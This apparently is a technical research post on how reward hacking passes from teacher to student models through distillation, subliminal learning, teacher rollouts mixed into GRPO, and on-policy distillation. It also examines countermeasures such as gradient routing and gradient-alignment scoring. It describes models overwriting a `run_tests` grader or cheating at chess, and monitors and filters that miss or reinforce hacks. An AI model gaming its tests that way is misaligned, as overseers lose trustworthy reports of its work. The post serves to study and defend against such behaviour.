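A student can move towards its teacher and still hack less at first. If the teacher took a single small gradient step to reduce some loss, Δ points along the negative gradient of that loss, so the student's step cannot increase it to first order. This is not guaranteed if the teacher went through hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. Suppose the teacher's update has two equal components, (1, 1), and the training inputs are a hundred times as sensitive to the first. The student's first step is then proportional to (1, 0.01). If one unit of the first component lowers some measure of hacking by 0.5 and one unit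 of the second raises it by 1, the teacher's score has gone up by 0.5, but the student's first step lowers its own score. With enough training, the second component catches up and the student hacks more too.

Removing the hacks also breaks the theorem's assumption that the student imitates the teacher's full distribution, because the filtered rollouts leave out part of it. Where the teacher would sometimes start to overwrite the grader, the filtered data train the student not to. Elsewhere in the response, they may still move the student towards the teacher. The theorem does not determine which effect is larger. Number lists avoid this problem because they contain no hacks to remove.

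SFT trains on sampled tokens, which adds noise, so its gradient matches the one above only on average. To measure the effect of this noise, Chen and colleagues gave the teacher a known activation vector and checked how well a student recovered it from number lists. Students trained on the full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while those trained on sampled tokens recovered it much less accurately even with tens of thousands. New samples from the same prompts helped as much as new prompts, so the large data requirement seems to come more from sampling noise than from a lack of varied inputs.

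A small set of filtered rollouts should therefore carry only a weak statistical trace. The GPT-4o-mini experiment had 146 examples, while a typical subliminal-learning experiment has 10,000 or more. This is another reason to suspect that the hacking came from the reasoning in those examples.

### What carries the trait

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues compared teachers with different biases and found that the teachers would continue a text differently at only about 5 to 18% of positions. Training on these "divergence tokens" alone still transferred the bias, while training on all the other tokens transferred little or nothing. Rephrasing the prompts mostly suppressed the transfer, even when the biased teacher wrote the answers, and so did mixing data from a Qwen and a Gemma teacher that had the same bias.

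Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain what such data change inside the student. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to shift its behavior. The researchers found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like one. A teacher given the vector instead of the prompt produced number lists that passed the preference to the student. Almost nothing transferred when the teacher kept the prompt but the researchers removed the vector's direction from its activations. Training shifted the student's activations in a direction closely aligned with the vector, and undoing the shift removed over half of the trait-related behavior.

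This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that a steering vector could produce directly in Qwen2.5-7B were mostly the ones its students acquired (correlation 0.75). But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports a conflicting result, that students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector but students of prompted teachers did not. A single vector also seems too simple for some learned skills, as a later experiment on letter counting shows.

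The trace can also be stored outside the model's weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients, called the first moment. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) copied this average from a model trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers into a matched control. This did not change the control's weights, so its outputs stayed the same at first, but the weights then drifted during further training on data that did not come from the teacher. Recovering the full effect on behavior required copying both the weights and the running average.

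In Xu's experiments, the direction of the trait also depended on later training. The same stored trace raised the preference for owls after one continuation, lowered it by an equal amount after another, and had almost no effect after a third. If hacking works the same way, a student that appears not to hack after distillation could become more or less prone to hacking depending on the reinforcement learning that follows. Resetting the optimizer between the two stages would clear the running average but leave the weights unchanged. However, Xu's main tests followed the models for only eight or sixteen updates, far fewer than in a 200-step GRPO run.

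### When the effect appears

Researchers have disagreed about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA. The rank of LoRA's added matrices limits how many independent directions an update can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the peak disappeared and transfer increased as the rank fell. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with rank-1 matrices named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

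Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints on training favor simple solutions, and that liking cats may be a simpler way to fit the lists than making thousands of small adjustments to digits. Penalizing large weight changes also strengthened transfer, as did using more unique examples. With enough data, full fine-tuning transferred the preference too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained transfer in a small model with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, whereas Blank and colleagues had seen none with either. LoRA and Adam therefore seem to make transfer easier but don't seem necessary for it.

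A student can pick up a trait from its teacher but show it only under the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. Under that prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. This fell to 13.0% with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%, and to 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. An experimenter who changes the system prompt between training and evaluation could easily miss a hack that did transfer.

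Even with matching prompts, the effect can be hard to reproduce. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports dropping subliminal learning as a planned test case. Fewer than 20% of the 25 runs across five models raised the target preference by more than five percentage points.

The evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from experiments on favorite animals and similar traits. Schrodi and colleagues also found that divergence tokens influence the transfer of misaligned tendencies. Blank and colleagues added emotions and writing styles, and Xu added trees and colors, but none of these studies tested reward hacking.

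### Number lists from a chess cheat

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested hacking directly, using an environment in which a model plays chess against an engine it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the state of the board. They optimized a steering vector that made Qwen3.6-27B try to cheat in nearly every game, and the steered model won 90.6% of its games. They then had the steered model continue number sequences and trained fresh copies of Qwen3.6-27B on 100,000 of the resulting lists.

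| Model | Share of games with hacking |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B before training | 10.9% |
| Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers | at most 7.3% |
| Students of the cheating teacher (three seeds) | 50.0%, 62.5% and 62.5% |

The students of the cheating teacher also won 43.2% of their games. Each seed played only 64 games, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Random steering vectors of the same strength did not raise the hack rate, so neither training on numbers nor steering the teacher is enough to cause the cheating.

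However, this setup differs from ordinary distillation on filtered rollouts in two ways. The students learned from the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, which avoided much of the sampling noise in SFT. Also, the teacher cheated because of a single vector that was also active while it wrote the numbers, whereas a teacher that learned to overwrite `run_tests` through reinforcement learning may have a habit that is active only on coding problems.

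Two other experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest how much these differences matter. In one, they fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on the token probabilities in about 90,000 of its number lists. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names, so a conditional habit can transfer in part. In the other, a student trained on sampled tokens from a steered teacher first answered in French only after about 3.4 million examples.

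The other experiment shows that a learned skill can transfer through sampled text with less data. A teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and students trained on its answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting. The best single steering vector reached 48.8%. On counts above the range used in training, the students got 11.1% right and the steering vector got none. The gain was largest when only the attention layers were trained in both teacher and student, which is not standard practice. With LoRA on all linear layers, the students reached 44.1%.

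These results make it plausible that a hack could pass to a student through filtered rollouts as a statistical trace. But none of the experiments has shown this with a teacher that learned its hack through reinforcement learning and a student trained on sampled, filtered solutions to the same kind of problem.

### The same data for a student from another family

An experimenter can tell readable traces from statistical ones by training a student from another model family on the same filtered rollouts. Reasoning that favors hacking should influence any student that can interpret it, while a statistical trace should have much less effect on a student with unrelated weights.

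The second student may also fail to hack because it is bad at learning the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues show how to check for this. They trained Nemotron-3-Nano, an Nvidia model, on a letter-counting teacher's answers that were unrelated to letter counting. Its letter-counting accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers and 9.8% before any training. It reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting, so it could learn the skill but had not picked it up from the teacher's other answers.

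For the replaceable grader, the teacher could be a Qwen3-4B that has learned to hack, and the students could be fresh copies of Qwen3-4B and of a Llama model of similar size. Each family needs two students, one trained on the hacking teacher's filtered rollouts and one on an honest Qwen3-4B's solutions to the same problems. These two students should be compared within each family, because the families may start with different hack rates and react differently to fine-tuning. In the re-contextualization experiment, for example, GPT-4.1's hack rate fell, and only the comparison with standard training showed that the reasoning had kept it higher than it would otherwise have been. A third Llama student, trained on unfiltered hacks, would show whether Llama can learn the exploit at all.

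If the filtered rollouts raise hacking by similar amounts in both families, the cause is probably something a reader could find in the text. If they raise it only in Qwen, a statistical trace is more likely, though Qwen might also respond more strongly to reasoning in its own style. Training again on the rollouts without their reasoning would help separate these explanations.

A small rise in the other model family is harder to interpret, because statistical traces sometimes transfer between families. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number lists from teachers with a preference for an animal, then counted the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control. The table gives the share of such runs and the median gain within them.

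| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the signal in these lists was simply how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers and drew each number independently, 40 to 92% of the same-model transfer survived in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. The models are small and the trait is a preference for an animal, so the figures may not carry over to hacking. They still suggest that a small effect in a second model family is weak evidence for a readable trace, and that an effect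 as large as the one in the teacher's own family would be much stronger evidence.

Researchers can also mistake readable traces for statistical ones. In "phantom transfer", a teacher with a preference, such as favoring the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove every answer that refers to the country. Students from other model families can still acquire the preference. Feng and colleagues report that in follow-up work, language models and people could often identify the preference by reading the filtered data. Two of the groups they cite attribute the cross-family transfer to these readable traces.

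The re-contextualization experiment compared different base models, but all of them came from OpenAI. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 probably share a checkpoint, so OpenAI models with different names may still be closely related. Training a Qwen or Llama student on the same 146 responses would be a cleaner test, and the data are public.

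## Adding a teacher's hacks to reinforcement learning

A researcher can also combine imitation and reinforcement learning in the same training step, by placing a few of the teacher's rollouts in each GRPO batch next to the student's own and weighting each rollout by its reward. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, did this to teach mathematics. For each problem, they grouped one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, with seven attempts by the student. On hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B's reward collapsed to zero when the model trained only on its own attempts, but rose steadily when the groups included the teacher's solutions. A teacher's hacks could reach a student in the same way, even if the student would never have found them.

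### The advantage of a teacher's hack

In its standard form, which *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) uses, GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the rollout's reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Some versions, including the one in Yan and colleagues' experiments, leave out the division. A teacher's rollout counts towards the mean like any other and receives its own advantage.

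Suppose a group contains one hack from the teacher, with a reward of 1, and seven failed attempts by the student, each with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.125, so the hack's advantage is 0.875, or about 2.65 when divided by the standard deviation of 0.33. If four of the failures were honest successes instead, the mean would be 0.625 and the hack's advantage would be 0.375, or about 0.77 when divided by the new standard deviation of 0.48. Each honest solution would have the same advantage as the hack, because it earned the same reward.

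GRPO therefore pushes the student hardest towards the hack on problems the student cannot solve. If all eight rollouts failed, every advantage would be zero and the student would learn nothing from the problem. Replacing one failure with a teacher's hack gives the group its only rewarded response, so the student learns from the hack. If the student's seven attempts all succeed, the hack's advantage is zero.

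Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards. When k rollouts in a group of G earn the higher of two rewards, each has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). A lone hack in the `run_tests` environment, where the rewards are 3.5 and 0.5, therefore also has an advantage of about 2.65.

### Tokens the student would not have written

GRPO also multiplies the advantage at each token by the current student's probability for the token divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. For the student's own rollouts, this ratio starts at 1 and changes as the student updates on the batch. For a teacher's rollout, the denominator should be the teacher's probability, but a researcher who has only the text can't compute it. Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1, which *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard practice.

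The ratio then equals p, the student's own probability for the token. In SFT, the gradient on a demonstrated token's logit is 1 − p. With the ratio, it becomes p(1 − p) times the advantage. If the student gives a probability of 0.001 to the token that starts a new `run_tests`, the gradient drops from 0.999 to about 0.001 for an advantage of 1. So the student can get better at continuing the hack while hardly becoming more likely to start it.

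Yan and colleagues ran into this problem when training on honest solutions. Training mostly reinforced teacher tokens to which the student already assigned a high probability, and the student's outputs quickly became less varied. To give unlikely tokens more weight, they replaced p in the objective with p/(p + 0.1). Zhong and colleagues divide p by either p or 0.1, whichever is larger, and treat the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. An implementation could also treat the teacher's rollout as if the student had written it, which puts the student's probability in the denominator. The table compares the resulting pushes for an advantage of 1, calculated from the formulas.

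| Treatment of the teacher's rollout | Push on a token with p = 0.001 | Push on a token with p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.999 | 0.050 |
| Student's own probability in the denominator | 0.999 | 0.050 |
| Teacher's probability set to 1 | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| Yan and colleagues' correction | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Zhong and colleagues' correction | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Zhong and colleagues regard all such objectives for teacher data as softened forms of SFT. The numbers in the table don't directly give learning speeds, because the Adam optimizer rescales each weight's updates. But two experiments that both "add teacher hacks to GRPO" can differ greatly in how strongly they teach the decision to hack, so a write-up should state which ratio the experiment used.

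Clipping causes another complication. For each token, GRPO uses the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where ρ is the ratio, A is the advantage, and ε is now a limit such as 0.2. With that limit, a token in a rollout with a positive advantage stops receiving gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a rollout with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. This keeps the student from changing too much on one batch.

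If the teacher's probability is set to 1, the ratio can never exceed 1, so clipping never restrains a rewarded hack. In a teacher's failed rollout, every token to which the student gives a probability below 0.8 is already past the lower limit and receives no gradient. Yan and colleagues therefore switch off clipping for the teacher's rollouts. If the denominator is the student's own probability instead, the limits work as intended, but the ratio starts at 1, so they can only take effect after the first update on a batch.

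*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) separates the effects of the ratio and of clipping. In its experiments on school-level mathematics, removing the ratio but keeping the clipping made almost no difference, while removing both made training collapse. In these experiments, the ratio compares the student with an older version of itself, so it has less to correct than it would with a separate teacher.

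### A warm-up with about 120 hacks

To save time, the single-card adaptation of the `run_tests` environment added the teacher's stored hacks to each batch of 32 rollouts for the first 30 steps. The student trained on about 120 of these hacks among its first 960 rollouts.

The student kept hacking after the teacher's hacks stopped. In runs of 60 steps with no countermeasure, it hacked on about 32% of held-out problems by the end. The untrained model hacked or attempted to hack at a rate of 0.09%. At that rate, 60 steps of 32 rollouts would contain fewer than two hacks or attempts, so the demonstrations very probably caused the early hacking.

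The student no longer needs the teacher after warm-up because it already produces some hacks itself. *vgrout-bootstrap-leetcode-s43*, a checkpoint from the same project, is Qwen3-4B after 20 warm-up steps on teacher demonstrations. It has a pass rate of about 0.37 and a hack rate of about 0.09 on the training problems, so a batch of 32 rollouts contains about three hacks for GRPO to reinforce.

### Vampires and werewolves

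The developer of the adaptation wanted to test a form of gradient routing, which confines unwanted learning to a removable part of the model. Ward, Hu and colleagues (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026) add two small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Rollouts that a monitor flags as hacks update only the "forget" adapter, while all other rollouts update both. After training, they delete the forget adapter. The monitor never changes the reward, so the student gets no extra reward for hacking in ways the monitor misses.

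This requires a monitor that recognizes hacks. The developer replaced it with a direction computed from about 20 pairs of hacking and honest solutions to coding problems. If a rollout aligned with this direction, training routed it to the removable adapter. As a placebo, the developer also built a direction from a contrast between vampires and werewolves, which should be unrelated to Python. The table gives the hack rates on held-out problems after the developer deleted the adapter.

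| Direction used for routing | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Hacking versus honest solutions | 0.000 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random direction | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

The placebo worked as well as the hack direction because of a mistake in the warm-up. All the added hacks came from the teacher and all the honest attempts came from the student, so a direction could sort the rollouts by which model wrote them, without responding to the hack. At the start of training, sorting this way would have worked almost as well as a perfect hack detector, because the student hardly ever hacked.

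It is easy to detect whether the teacher or the student wrote a text, because the teacher's text usually contains more tokens that are unlikely under the student. Those tokens also produce larger updates in SFT. Some difference can remain even when the student writes most of the text. When Zhong and colleagues gave a student the beginning of an expert's solution and let it write the rest, the student assigned markedly lower probabilities to its own continuation than to its ordinary rollouts.

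The adaptation's stored hacks also have a recognizable style. Many contain comments marking the code as unfinished, such as a chess puzzle solution labeled as a placeholder that returns 0. A direction that responds to such comments could detect these hacks but miss those the student later writes in its own style.

The random direction is a weaker control than it seems because, unlike the hack and placebo directions, it lay outside the space of changes the adapters could make. The rate of 0.094 is also only three hacks in 32 problems, too few to distinguish confidently from zero. The developer interprets the drop from 0.323 as a sign that even a random direction could partly sort the rollouts.

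Deleting an adapter may by itself explain some of that drop. Ward and colleagues ran a control without routing, in which every rollout updated both adapters. After they deleted one adapter, the model hacked in about 22% of its responses, compared with a majority for a model trained without any intervention. The control used a different environment and some additional training on hack-free problems, so the figures are not directly comparable. A closer control for the `run_tests` experiment would split the rollouts at random and delete the same adapter.

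### Two repairs

The simplest fix is to add as many honest solutions from the teacher as hacks, so that a rollout's author no longer indicates whether it is a hack. The project's released demonstrations include 215 hacks and 126 correct solutions, and every correct solution is to a problem that also has a hack.

These solutions came from Qwen3-8B, which received a reference solution to each problem and had to reword it. The hacks were not made this way, so the two kinds of demonstration may still differ in ways unrelated to hacking. They also differ in problem difficulty, because the 89 problems without a solution are ones Qwen3-8B failed to solve. Using hacks only from the other 126 problems would remove this difference.

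Balanced demonstrations still differ from an ordinary GRPO batch, in which many rollouts are honest attempts that fail. These failures matter because a hack may be much harder to tell from a bad solution than from a working one. A hack often contains a bad solution too, followed by code that replaces the grader. A researcher could add the teacher's honest failures to the batch, but matching the student's mix would take more of them.

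The other fix is to stop using the teacher once the student has begun to hack, save the student, and start every comparison from that checkpoint. The student writes all later rollouts, so which model wrote a rollout no longer indicates whether it is a hack. The project's later experiments use the 20-step checkpoint this way.

However, the warm-up has already changed the checkpoint's weights, and deleting an adapter added later cannot undo that. The experiment therefore tests only whether routing contains the further growth of hacking. The developer considers the shortcut valid because the later learning takes place in new adapters. That is reasonable for comparing countermeasures, but not for studying transfer. Repeating a run from the same checkpoint with different random seeds also does not capture variation between warm-ups.

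When the developer removed the teacher's rollouts, steering directions recognized hacks poorly. The developer then tried using the hack direction only to set the starting weights of the two adapters, with no routing during training. Deleting the removable adapter cut hacking from 52.9% to 19.5%. But when the developer reversed the direction, the model hacked at a similar rate after the deletion, 22%, so the drop may have had little to do with the direction.

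Ward and colleagues' results suggest that routing can work even when the same model writes all the rollouts. They began with a Qwen3-8B that had learned from the Countdown-Code demonstrations and hacked in 4.7% of its responses. They then trained it only on its own rollouts. Their monitor caught only hacks that made the checker accept anything. Penalizing the flagged responses stopped those hacks, but the model learned to remove the rule against reusing numbers in about 26% of its responses. With routing, the model made the checker accept anything in up to 38% of its responses before deletion, and almost all hacking disappeared afterwards. Its solve rate when hacking was impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

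They also used routing to distil teacher agents' records into Qwen3-32B. Half of the records contained hacks, and only a fifth of these were labelled. When a prompt told the student trained with routing to hack, it hacked on none of 99 held-out tasks. The untrained model and a student trained on perfectly filtered records each hacked on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods produced little hacking, and routing had no clear advantage. Each method was run with only one seed.

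Routing has its own weaknesses. If the model with both adapters starts hacking in every rollout, there are no legitimate successes left to reinforce. Some of what it learns about the intended task may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed.

### When the teacher scores the student's own rollouts

On-policy distillation avoids mixing authors, because the student writes every rollout and the teacher only scores it. In the usual version, each token has the advantage

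A = log p_T − log p_S

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for it. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher rates it higher than the student does. On average, this reduces the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. A forward-KL version instead trains the student on the teacher's preferred tokens at each position in the student's rollout.

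A hacking teacher would strongly favor the first token of an attempt to overwrite the grader. If the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.001, the advantage is about 5.3. But in the reverse-KL version, the student receives this signal only when it samples the token, about once per thousand visits to that decision.

*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training teachers to make an artificial error, ending a list one item early, in about a fifth of their outputs. Their students initially almost never made this error. After 42 training steps, forward-KL distillation raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 percentage points across four model families, while reverse-KL distillation raised them by less than 0.05 percentage points.

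Suppose the teacher makes the error with probability q and the student with probability p. Forward KL changes the student's log-odds of making it by an amount proportional to q − p, the same balance as in SFT. Reverse KL changes them in proportion to

p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

where logit q is log(q/(1 − q)). When q is 0.2 and p is 0.0007, the reverse-KL push is about 50 times weaker. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues enlarged the reverse-KL gradient at the error decision to match the size of the forward-KL one. The students then learned the error in both model pairs they tried.

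A low starting rate offers only limited protection. Three of eight Qwen3 runs picked up the error under reverse KL when training continued for 210 steps. Qwen3 students that began with the error in at least 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps, while those that began at 0.05% or less did not. Untrained Qwen3-4B hacks or tries to hack in 0.09% of its `run_tests` rollouts, between these two figures. The threshold varied between model pairs, and ending a list early is much simpler than hacking, so these results don't predict what Qwen3-4B would do. They do show that a teacher could amplify hacks too rare for most evaluations to detect.

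A teacher can also amplify bad behavior in a student that the teacher itself rarely shows. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The table gives results on competition problems.

| Model | Correct | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
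| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Before training began, Cui and colleagues ranked the student's responses by the teacher's average advantage. The highest-ranked ones were unusually long and repetitive and almost never correct, probably because repeated text is easy to predict. Even a teacher that would rarely start to repeat itself can still give each next token a high probability once the student has started repeating.

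Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, with the teacher's score as the proxy reward. Filtering the teacher's own rollouts would not have prevented it, since they contained almost nothing to remove. The problem was not visible in the training loss either, which fell as smoothly as in a successful run. An easy check would be to score a sample of the student's responses before training and read the ones the teacher ranks highest.

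When the researchers ignored responses that reached the length limit, average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student already trained with SFT prevented the collapse and gave an average accuracy of 16.4%, although that student was also stronger to begin with. Ignoring overlong responses would not help against a short function that overwrites a grader. All these experiments used small models and mathematics problems, and neither Cui and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a teacher that had learned to tamper with tests.

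*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the success of on-policy distillation depends more on whether the teacher's scores separate correct from incorrect student rollouts than on how capable the teacher is. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) proposes a filter that discards a rollout if the teacher's overall score for it disagrees with the reward.

This filter could increase hacking if the reward is hackable. Suppose a rollout overwrites the grader and an honest teacher gives it a low score. The filter would discard the rollout because the low score conflicts with its high reward, and the student would lose a signal that discourages hacking. A hacking teacher would also score the rollout highly, so the filter would keep it and training would reinforce the hack.

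## Scoring each rollout's gradient against a hack direction

Before starting a long run, a researcher can compare each rollout's gradient with a hack direction built from a few examples of hacks and honest solutions. The gradient determines how training on the rollout would change the student's weights, so it shows more directly what the rollout teaches. Filters that rely on the rollout's text or reward can miss this.

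### Building the direction

The construction requires a copy of the student and about 20 pairs of answers. The loss is the SFT loss, the sum of −log p over the tokens of a response.

1. Choose about 20 prompts from the task and write a hack hₖ and a clean solution cₖ for each prompt xₖ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each answer without updating the student.
3. Subtract each clean gradient from the hack gradient for the same prompt, and average the differences to get the hack direction v.
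4. For each rollout i, compute the loss gradient gᵢ and its cosine with v. This cosine is the gradient alignment.

With n pairs and loss ℓ, the formulas are

v = (1/n) Σₖ [∇ℓ(hₖ | xₖ) − ∇ℓ(cₖ | xₖ)]

cos(gᵢ, v) = gᵢ · v / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

The signs are easy to get wrong. A loss gradient points towards weights that make a response less likely, and training moves the weights the other way. Since gᵢ and v both come from loss gradients, the sign reversals cancel, and a positive cosine means that training on the rollout pushes the student towards hacks. Moving the weights towards hacking directly means subtracting v from them. Mixing conventions, for example by using gradients of log-probability for the rollouts and gradients of loss for v, reverses every score. A researcher can catch this mistake by checking that hacks score higher than their clean partners on a few pairs that weren't used to compute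 v.

The subtraction removes whatever the two answers share. If both begin with the same solution and the hack then defines its own `run_tests`, the shared tokens have identical gradients that cancel exactly, so only the tokens from where the answers diverge contribute to v.

### Why alignment should say anything about transfer

Let D be the average loss on the hacks minus the average loss on the clean answers. The gradient of D is v. One step of plain gradient descent on rollout i, with step size η, changes the weights by −ηgᵢ, so to first order

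change in D ≈ −η gᵢ · v

If the dot product is positive, D falls and the hacks become more likely relative to the clean answers. Because the losses are sums of log-probabilities, a fall of 0.1 in D multiplies the odds of a hack against its clean partner by a geometric average of about 1.11 (e^0.1) over the pairs. For SFT on many rollouts, the total predicted change is the sum of the changes predicted for each rollout.

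Nothing in this argument requires rollout i to contain a hack. The score could therefore, in principle, pick up the statistical traces that survive filtering. (The subliminal-learning theorem uses a similar first-order argument, with the teacher's weight change in place of v.)

The prediction has limits even when the algebra holds. D compares two fixed sets of texts, and a student can assign higher odds to a hack without sampling it, such as when the odds rise from one in a billion to one in a million. D also falls when both kinds of answer become less likely but the clean ones drop further. Recording the dot products with the average hack gradient and the average clean gradient separately would reveal this. v describes the student at its current weights, so it goes out of date as training proceeds.

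Older methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data use similar approximations. Influence functions, which came from statistics, use the inverse Hessian of the loss to estimate how a model would change without a given sample. TracIn (2020) leaves out the Hessian and sums gradient dot products over checkpoints saved during training.

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) adapted TracIn to choose training data for a particular skill. It ranked about 270,000 instruction examples by how well their gradients matched those of a few examples of the target task, then trained Llama-2-7B on the top 5%. The model scored 50.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 56.2 on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test. Training on a random 5% gave 46.5 and 52.7. This suggests that gradient similarity can predict part of what a model will learn, at least for useful skills.

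### Cosine and dot product in a small example

The table applies the formulas to four invented gradients for a model with three weights, using a hack direction v = (2, 0, 1) and a step size of 0.01.

| Gradient | Cosine with v | Dot product with v | Change in D | Odds of a hack multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.85 | 6 | −0.06 | 1.06 |
| (−1, 2, 0) | −0.40 | −2 | +0.02 | 0.98 |
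| (30, 10, 0) | 0.85 | 60 | −0.60 | 1.82 |
| (10, 100, 0) | 0.09 | 20 | −0.20 | 1.22 |

The gradient (30, 10, 0) is ten times (3, 1, 0), so it has the same cosine with v and ten times the effect. The last gradient has almost no alignment with v, but it is so long that it raises the odds of a hack more than (3, 1, 0) does.

The cosine is better for sorting rollouts into likely hacks and likely honest solutions, because a long or surprising response does not get a high score just for having a large gradient. The dot product is better for predicting how much a set of rollouts will change the student, because dot products, unlike cosines, add up over a dataset. A study of transfer needs to report both, along with the length of each gradient, so that readers can see whether a large dot product comes from the gradient's direction or only from its length.

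*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) found that a high cosine among gradients doesn't guarantee a large change in behavior. Rosser computed the gradients of 5,000 instruction examples for a fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, extracted 500 directions that groups of examples shared, and moved the weights along five of them. One direction raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, although the gradients behind it had an average cosine of only 0.10. Another came from gradients with an average cosine of 0.65 but raised yes-or-no answers by only 12 percentage points. The same test would work for a hack direction. If moving the weights a small distance along −v does not raise the hack rate, the direction may not represent hacking.

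Cosines of 0.85 are also unlikely in practice. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.001 for a million weights, so even a cosine of 0.02 would be far larger than expected between random directions. It may still not reflect hacking, because gradients from the same kind of coding problem share components that have nothing to do with hacking. A placebo direction, built the same way from an unrelated contrast, gives a fairer comparison.

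### When Adam takes the step

The first-order argument assumes that the weights move along −gᵢ. Adam instead divides each coordinate of its averaged gradient by √s, where s is a running average of that coordinate's squared gradients. This can change the sign of a score. For example, if v = (2, 0, 1), the gradient (−1, 2, 4) has a dot product of 2 with v. If √s is (0.5, 1, 4), the rescaled gradient is (−2, 2, 1), and its dot product with v is −3.

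Xia and colleagues therefore replaced each training example's gradient with the update that Adam would make. If s barely changes during the step, the researcher can divide v by √s once instead of dividing every rollout's gradient, because (gᵢ/√s) · v = gᵢ · (v/√s). Adam's running average of past gradients also affects the step, but every rollout in a batch shares it, so it doesn't change their ranking.

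Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, tested how much a training sample's contribution depends on the optimizer. They estimated each sample's contribution by retraining a model on random subsets of the data, once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and once with Adam. The two sets of contributions had a correlation of only 0.06. The paper gives two figures, 0.11 and 0.74, for how well SGD-style scores match true contributions under Adam, so it is unclear how much accuracy they lose. The score designed for Adam had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured changes.

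### Computing the score on adapter weights

A full gradient for Qwen3-4B has about four billion numbers, too many to store for thousands of rollouts, so researchers often compute gradients only for LoRA adapters. Xia and colleagues did this for Llama-2-7B, and their gradients were less than 2% the size of full ones.

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. If G is the gradient for the whole matrix, the adapter's gradients are

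gradient of B = (α/r) G Aᵀ

gradient of A = (α/r) Bᵀ G

*Beyond Zero Initialization* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard initialization, in which A is random and B is zero. The gradient of A contains B as a factor, as the update formula in *LoRA-One* (2025) shows, so that gradient is exactly zero at the first step. The A matrices, which are half of the adapter's matrices, then contribute nothing to v or gᵢ.

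The gradient of B is still informative because it is the full gradient multiplied by a random matrix, and on average the dot product of two such gradients is proportional to the dot product of the full ones. But a researcher must compute v and the rollouts' gradients with the same random initialization of A. Otherwise, their coordinates do not match and the score is meaningless.
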